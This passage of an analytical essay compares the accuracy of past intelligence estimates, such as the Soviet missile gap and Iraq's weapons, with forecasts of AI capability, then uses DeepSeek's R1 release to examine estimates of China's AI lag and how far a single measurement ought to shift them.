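| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 200 (Air Force), 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |

The true number of launchers in 1961 was probably about six or fewer.

The early figures were based mainly on what Soviet industry could produce if it tried. But the first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so the Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. The analysts had a reasonable estimate of what the Soviets could build and mistook it for a forecast of what they would build. The estimates also reflected the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave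 the lowest.

U-2 spy planes had found hardly any Soviet missile launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the country and could have missed many. American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960, and their first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the satellites had covered most of the places where analysts expected to find missiles. If the Soviets had had a hundred launchers, the satellites would almost certainly have photographed some of them, so finding so few was strong evidence that few existed.

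### Iraq's weapons programmes

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was expanding its programmes, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They estimated its chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned officials and scientists. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. The agencies were right that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

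United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so much of the agencies' evidence was old. The newer evidence included a story invented by an informant code-named Curveball, tanker trucks near suspected weapons sites, and aluminium tubes that most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

Analysts had two good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme much further along than intelligence agencies had believed. Many analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, so they took missing evidence as proof of good concealment. But a country with no weapons would also show no evidence of them, so the lack of evidence should at least have made analysts less confident.

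Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the intelligence failure on Iraq, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion. If he was right, their main fault was overconfidence. A judgment that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons would still have been wrong, but it would have shown readers that the case was weak.

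### Scoring intelligence forecasts

Measuring how often intelligence analysts are right requires scoring many of their judgments, including routine ones. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, and 94% of the time the probability was on the correct side of 50%.

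The average Brier score was 0.074, which splits as described earlier into

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

Someone who used the overall rate as the probability of every event would have scored 0.240. Most of the analysts' improvement on that score came from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence: events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast. The best simple correction was to change forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 90% to 100%, with similar changes at the low end. This reduced the typical gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, though a correction fitted to old forecasts would probably help less with new ones. The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

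Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, which were about a fifth of those with numerical probabilities. Including them with partial scores would have raised the Brier score only to 0.090. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), they had to set aside 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts as too vague to score. The rest again showed good discrimination, and they found no sign that this was mainly because the topics were easy.

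The American record is more mixed. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with an internal market in which intelligence staff traded on the same questions. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the truth. But the reports expressed likelihoods in words, so other analysts had to guess what probabilities the writers meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* argues that these guesses were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions. Those opinions were about as accurate as the market, so the reports may have seemed less accurate partly because of how readers translated them into numbers.

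In *Assessing Assessments*, Hetherington and Dear, two British military intelligence officers, repeat a well-known claim that forecasters without secret information were 30% more accurate than American intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that part of the difference came from a better method of combining the outsiders' forecasts. Hetherington and Dear found no British scores to report, because in about 2016 British military intelligence kept no record of how its predictions turned out.

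### Are hidden capabilities harder to judge than events?

The Canadian analysts mostly forecast political and military events, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. Estimates of hidden capabilities are probably less accurate, for several reasons.

A rival's capabilities can be harder to estimate than events are to forecast, partly because a government can hide a weapons plant more easily than an election result. An event forecast usually has two possible outcomes, while an estimate of a stockpile can be off by a factor of eight. Analysts can also adjust their forecasts after learning whether a war has started, but they may wait decades to learn how many missiles a rival had. Estimates of things that stay secret can't be scored, so scoring leaves out the worst cases. Mandel and Barnes scored only forecasts and excluded the quarter of judgments that explained past or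 current events.

The most relevant evidence is Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Miller found that the judgments were quite overconfident early on but improved over time. This suggests that agencies can learn to judge hidden programmes, at least when they watch the same kind of programme for decades.

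The same paper reports a survey of almost 1,900 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were about as overconfident about present facts as about future events, which is some evidence against the idea that judging the present is inherently harder than predicting the future. However, the questions had public answers that no rival was trying to conceal. For example, officials were asked whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

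The officials were overconfident and the Canadian analysts underconfident, possibly because the officials answered from intuition, while the analysts knew their subjects, consulted colleagues and had to defend each judgment to a manager. Two minutes of training made the officials noticeably less overconfident.

### What does "likely" mean?

Most intelligence reports give probabilities in words. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

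Kent later proposed fixed ranges of probability for such words. The American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has included its own ranges since 2015, and British Defence Intelligence used a different set when Hetherington and Dear wrote.

| Term | Kent (1964) | American standard | British Defence Intelligence, about 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | More than 90% |
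| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | 45–55% | No such term |
| Unlikely or improbable | 20–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Remote chance | 2–12% | 1–5% | Less than 10% |

The American scale also has "very likely" (80–95%) and "very unlikely" (5–20%), so where a British analyst wrote "unlikely", an American would have written "very unlikely".

A standard doesn't help readers who neither know it nor look it up. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing the American terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Only 32% of the answers fell within the official ranges. When the range appeared in brackets after each term, 66% did. Letting readers click through to a table of the ranges made little difference.

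Misreading an estimate can affect decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouraging.

If a calibrated analyst uses a phrase to mean 90% and the reader takes it to mean 70%, the reader's expected Brier score is worse by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is more than half of the Canadian analysts' average score. Those analysts kept their numbers out of the finished reports, so their readers saw only words. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that accuracy fell substantially if readers relied on their own interpretations of the words, and they recommended printing the numbers.

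Numbers also make it possible to score analysts and correct their habits, as with the Canadian forecasts. Many analysts still dislike using numbers. Some fear that "70%" sounds like a measurement when it is only a judgment, though they could give a range instead. Others say nobody can test the probability of a one-off event, but Hetherington and Dear answer that an analyst's whole record can still be tested.

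A better objection is that warnings can prevent the events they predict. If a commander reinforces a position because of a forecast attack, and the enemy then calls off the attack, a correct forecast will look wrong. But this problem hardly affects estimates of current capability, because a report about a rival's missiles doesn't change how many the rival already has.

Readers can also miss that an estimate given in words has no time frame. Hetherington and Dear point out that Britain's "severe" terrorism threat level means an attack is "highly likely", or 75–85% on the scale used at the time, within an unspecified period, so nobody can tell whether the estimate was right.

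### What separated the better estimates from the worse

The most accurate estimates came from using serial numbers and satellite photographs to count what the rival had already built. The rival had not produced this evidence for analysts to find, and analysts could work out how complete their sample was. The least accurate estimates came from reasoning about what the rival could or would build, with assumptions in place of missing observations. Analysts who reasoned this way underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its atomic bomb and overestimated its missile force, because it built far fewer missiles than it could have.

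Good analysts also had several independent measures and took disagreements between them seriously. They checked chassis numbers against gearbox numbers. But when estimates of gun production contradicted the low figures for assault guns, the analysts kept the low figures, and the gun estimates turned out to be right. The Department of Energy's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes were a similar sign that an estimate might be wrong.

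These four cases don't show how often intelligence estimates are wrong, because they are a selected sample. People study failures that led to wars or panics, while an accurate estimate of a rival's weapons may stay classified and seldom prompts an inquiry. The tank case is famous partly because it makes a good statistics exercise. Analysts can learn from a case only if the truth later became known. In these four, it was revealed by captured archives, a nuclear test, a new kind of satellite and an invasion. Three of the four errors were overestimates, but that doesn't justify assuming current estimates of Chinese AI are too high.

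## How accurate have past estimates and forecasts of AI capability been?

Estimates of what AI can do now need to be scored separately from forecasts of what it will do. An estimate of the compute used to build an existing model is already right or wrong when it is made, even if nobody finds out for years. A forecast of next year's best benchmark score can still be wrong even if the forecaster knows everything about the present. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to show some patterns, but there is almost no record of how accurate estimates of the present have been.

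### Estimates of what already exists

Nobody can check an outsider's compute estimate until the developer publishes the true figure, and leading developers rarely do. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. OpenAI has not confirmed or corrected this, so the interval is untested. The interval is much narrower than Epoch AI's general grade for such models, which allows a factor of 31 either way, so a true figure of 10²⁶ would fall within the grade's range but outside the interval. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ with an interval of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, is also untested.

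DeepSeek-V3 can be used to test estimates in hindsight, because DeepSeek published enough to calculate its training compute in two ways. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main training run took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and the 8-bit number format, and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation, would have estimated 4.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high because DeepSeek's utilisation was only about 23%. An analyst who also wrongly assumed a 16-bit format would have come within about 12% at 40% utilisation, because the error in the format nearly cancels the error in utilisation.

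Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on guesses even when a developer discloses its hardware use. OpenAI said its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. To estimate the total at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI still had to assume 30% utilisation and add a tenth for later training. The estimate would be about a quarter lower if it used DeepSeek's utilisation instead.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contains two more figures that someone later checked. One is OpenAI's claim about its o3 model's performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The other is an estimate of AI companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve).

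| Quantity | Original figure | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's training compute (test in hindsight) | 4.4–7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 to 2.2 times too high |
| o3's score on FrontierMath | About 25% | 18.7% | 1.3 times too high |
| Leading AI companies' annualised revenue, end of 2024 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.4 times too low |

The revenue figure was too low because it used a number for OpenAI from August. OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 separately, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect different set-ups.

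Three cases are far too few to judge calibration, and none of the original figures came with a stated probability. The best evidence on the accuracy of compute estimates is still Epoch AI's own test on hidden figures, described earlier, in which the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differ by more than that. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The update also cites an April survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times.

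Nobody can score estimates of China's lag either, because that would require knowing what each side had in-house and when. A rough consistency check is sometimes possible. In August 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index implied a lag of about four months. The AI Futures forecasters pointed out that, if the lag were that short, China should already have had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. That seemed false to them, so the lag was probably longer than four months.

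### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict several benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it solved 50%. They expected a score of 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the result was 68%.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the MATH result was in the "far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Over the whole contest, Steinhardt himself and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, still guessed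 too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put similar questions to 169 superforecasters and experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions with known answers. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened. (QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.)

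| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule.

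The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. In November and December 2025, it asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

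That miss is less striking than it sounds. A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of the 15 about one time in twenty. But the panel was forecasting the best reported score, so its forecast was still wrong.

In April and May 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI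 Timelines*, 2026).

The experts' median implied that horizons would double about every seven months. Two forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, which would have taken the record to about 6 hours by the end of December. It is too early to score the forecasts, but the experts' forecast will be too low if any model adds another 20 minutes to the record.

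### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey at the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. Some also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
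| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

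Overall, 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But these intervals cover only seven results, so a single result could make many of them right or wrong together. If OpenAI and Anthropic had grown more slowly, dozens of people would have been right about revenue instead of wrong.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made afterwards were somewhat too high, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

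Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

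The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes, but its questions don't resolve until the year is over.

### Forecasts that their authors graded

The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated results on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion.

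On 13 August 2026, a forecaster graded her own January predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Of the easier five, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a passable visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it could not quite make a coherent four-minute video yet. Of the harder five, which included planning a wedding, only publishable mathematics research was arguably within reach.

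Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed doesn't establish this by itself. By August, AI had completed about three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, while a calibrated forecaster would expect four and one by December. Her impression of speed comes mostly from how early and decisively the mathematics results arrived.

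*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its author's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress looked faster. By March she considered 24 hours clearly too low. Whether it was too low depends on how METR treats cheating, since its results for GPT-5.6 Sol were below 24 hours under one scoring rule and far above it under the others.

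*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made more detailed predictions. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year's worth of predicted progress took about 18 months. Its results varied:

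- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had it there in June.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace or at 66%, depending on whether the comparison uses the forecasters' model or the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

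The 65% figure depends on the graders' choice to average their results by category. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a pace of 75%, because seven of them were about computing power and most of those were on schedule. The graders preferred categories because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. That is reasonable, but they were choosing the weights used to grade their own forecasts.

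In August 2026, they put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as a single figure. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new figure doesn't show that progress sped up. The biggest miss was now public concern about AI, which had hardly changed in the poll they used.

Loose wording can also let a weak result count as a success. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It counted the prediction as correct after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a web development ranking in July, but noted that this did not make Kimi K3 the best model overall.

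### Dates for general AI

Metaculus also collects forecasts of when AI will reach human-level ability across many kinds of task. One of its questions is about "weakly general AI", which it defines by a short list of tests. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the median forecast for this question in early 2026 was February 2028. By 26 July, Metaculus's own question list showed August 2028.

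The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved six months later over about six months. This would happen even if forecasters' view of progress stayed the same, because if they think the event has the same chance of happening every month, their median moves a month later with each month that passes without it. The date for the more demanding "general AI" moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032, so the later date for weakly general AI is poor evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic.

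The AI Futures forecasters changed direction too. Their expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

Neither kind of movement shows who is right, because none of these dates has arrived. Anthropic's bold forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

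### Do the errors run one way?

The record supports only part of the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how much AI will change in practice.

| | Forecasts were too low | Forecasts were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Steinhardt's contests; the 2022 tournament; the Forecasting Research Institute's panel; AI Digest on Cybench and OSWorld | *AI 2027* and AI Digest on SWE-bench Verified; Cotra on most benchmarks in 2025 |
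| Practical effects | AI Digest, Cotra and *AI 2027* on revenue; AI Digest on biological and chemical risk | AI Digest, Cotra and *AI 2027* on public concern; *AI 2027* on company valuations |

Revenue is the clearest exception. It measures practical use about as directly as anything does, and even people who expected fast progress greatly underestimated it. Many AI Digest forecasters assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

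The predictions that overestimated AI's practical effects were mostly about how society would react. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected, but that the surge of AI propaganda he predicted did not come. *AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, largely because its estimate of the speedup at the time, in early 2025, was already too high.

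For benchmarks, the direction of the error depends heavily on who is forecasting. Superforecasters' predictions have been too low every time, and experts' predictions were too low by less. The AI Digest respondents, whom the site recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, were about right. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But expecting fast progress doesn't seem to explain the group's accuracy, because respondents who expected this to happen later scored slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Following the field closely may matter more.

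Forecasters may also have learned from earlier surprises, since the errors of 2021 and 2022 were much larger than those for 2025. Learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the institute's panel still made programming forecasts that were too low in late 2025.

The superforecasters' caution about AI doesn't come from a general doubt about technology. In the 2022 tournament, they expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Raising all their technology forecasts because they underestimated AI would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

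### What a trend fitted before 2024 would have missed

Extending a trend was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but it fails when the trend changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

GPT-4 Turbo held the top score in April 2024, with 127. An analyst who extended the old trend from there would have predicted

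127 + 8.3 × 1.6 years ≈ 141

for November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The prediction would have been 13 points too low, and the old trend would not have reached 154 until June 2027, 19 months late. The 90% interval for the old slope was 6 to 11 points a year. Even at 11, the prediction would have been only 145.

An interval for the slope therefore understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for changes in the slope. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the change, but the timing fits only loosely. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024.

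The example also benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI picked the break that best fitted 17 record-setting models, and some of the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's interval, for example, runs from 115 to 133. An analyst in early 2024 could hardly have told a slope of 8 from a slope of 12. But that uncertainty was a reason to give a wide interval, which might have included 154.

### How many questions would be enough?

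Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events an 85% chance. An observer wants to know whether the events really happen 85% of the time or only 70%. The observer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly calling a calibrated forecaster overconfident, and wants an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The number of independent questions needed is roughly

((1.64 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.85 − 0.70))² ≈ 42

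The square roots measure how much a single outcome varies in each case, and 1.64 and 0.84 correspond to the two chosen risks. With 42 questions, about 36 events would happen on average if the forecaster is calibrated, and about 29 if the forecaster is overconfident.

The AI forecasting exercises described here can be judged on only a few results. Ten questions in the AI Digest survey for 2025 have known answers, and the 2022 tournament's findings on AI rest mainly on four benchmark results.

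Those results are also far from independent. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would make their forecasts look absurd. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the Olympiad gold. Giving 2.3% to something that then happens is a bad miss, but even calibrated forecasters will do it a few times.

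Benchmarks change, which adds errors unrelated to forecasting. A major update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks use live web data. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the year's final OSWorld score from 66% to 73%, which made the median forecast look less accurate.

Even a small correlation between outcomes greatly raises the number of questions needed, just as shared mistakes reduce the value of averaging estimates. With a correlation of 0.02, it takes about 257 questions to match 42 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand questions provide less information than five independent ones. Adding benchmarks to a survey about next year's models would therefore help very little, while repeating a short survey over many years would help much more.

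## How far should an estimate move when new evidence contradicts it?

Few people who forecast AI progress answer enough questions to show whether they are calibrated. Most revise their views after a single striking event. The event that most changed views of Chinese AI was DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025.

### Views of the lag before R1

| Date | Speaker | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
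| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | About two years |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Two to three years |
| October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI | Five months, for his company's newest model |
| December 2024 | Schmidt again | No figure, but China had caught up remarkably in six months |

None of them gave an interval, and Lee had a product to promote. But opinion was shifting before R1 appeared. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024, two months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anyone who followed Chinese releases closely had less reason to be surprised in January than someone who remembered only the figure "two to three years".

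### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were six or seven months old. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI had done with o1. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on a mathematics competition (79.8% to 79.2%) but lower on the GPQA science questions (71.5% to 75.7%).

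Epoch AI later gave R1 139.3 on its capabilities index. That puts it between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), which was four months old when R1 came out, and o1 (142.7), which was one month old. R1 therefore lagged by between one and four months. The upper end is probably fairer, because Epoch AI puts the shortest gap since 2023 at four months.

DeepSeek published its R1 model and paper on 20 January, but investors didn't panic until 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history, as 80,000 Hours recounts. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. The model and paper had already been public for a week, so investors were reacting mostly to the attention R1 was getting. DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of the download charts, and users could watch the model reason, which was new to most of them.

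### What the $6 million paid for

In its V3 report, DeepSeek calculated the famous $5.576 million cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers V3's final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek wrote, and also salaries, the cost of buying chips, and the extra training for R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that this extra training had cost $294,000.

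Many people compared the $6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) likens this to saying that DeepSeek spent less on apples than OpenAI spent on food. Renting V3's 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would have cost $36 million, and DeepSeek had many more chips.

A fairer comparison is with the final training run of a similar American model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and estimated that the cost of reaching a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3, released months later, therefore cost roughly what the trend predicted. The comparison is sound, although Amodei was arguing for export controls and ran a competitor.

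### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

| Source | Estimate | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 report, December 2024 | 2,048 H800s, for the final run only | About 2,000 |
| Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | About 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | About 24,500, if the rest were H20s |
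| Minutes of Liang Wenfeng's remarks, May 2026 | About 20,000 H-series chips | About 20,000 |

The two figures of 50,000 represent very different amounts of computing power, so they don't confirm each other. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but an H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules, has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Measured by computing power, the SemiAnalysis estimate is half of Wang's and close to the number in Liang's minutes, although the minutes are unconfirmed and date from 16 months later.

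### How judgements moved afterwards

On 29 January 2025, Amodei put DeepSeek 7 to 10 months behind. Two days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 141.0 on Epoch AI's index, a little above DeepSeek's R1. According to thezvi, it was very clear within two weeks that American labs were still ahead.

The lasting change was smaller. In 2025, David Sacks said the United States had been only "maybe three to six months ahead" since DeepSeek's launch, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. DeepSeek then fell further behind. Its V3.2 model, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about level with a Google model from March and below OpenAI's o3 from April, so it lagged by about eight months. By the same method, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model when it came out that November, was about seven months behind.

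Some of the revisions in January were justified. Anyone who still estimated a lag of two or three years had to shorten it a lot. R1 also showed that a lab with limited chips could reproduce a new kind of training within months, which is evidence about how fast methods spread.

The claims that China had caught up and that frontier AI no longer needed many chips were overreactions to DeepSeek's R1. R1 came out just before a series of American releases, when DeepSeek looked closest to the American developers. Reasoning training was also at an early stage and still took little compute, so a shortage of chips mattered less than it would later. Many people also assumed that the gap would keep shrinking until China led, but following is easier than leading.

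### Weighing a surprise

The formula for combining estimates given earlier also determines how far one new measurement should move an existing estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (measurement − old estimate)

weight = old variance / (old variance + variance of the measurement error)

Suppose an analyst thinks the lag is 9 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months. A measurement from a new release then gives 4 months. If the measurement has a standard error of 3 months, it gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5, and the estimate moves halfway, to 6.5 months. If the standard error is 6 months, the weight is 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.2, and the estimate moves only to 8 months.

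The weight a new measurement deserves depends on how accurate it is compared with what the analyst already knew, not on how surprising it is. A measurement of zero months would move the estimate further than a measurement of 4 months, but by the same share of the distance between the old estimate and the measurement. For a single model release, the error is often several months, because it includes the effects of the choice of tests, the rule for matching models, and any training aimed at the tests.

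### When the rule fails

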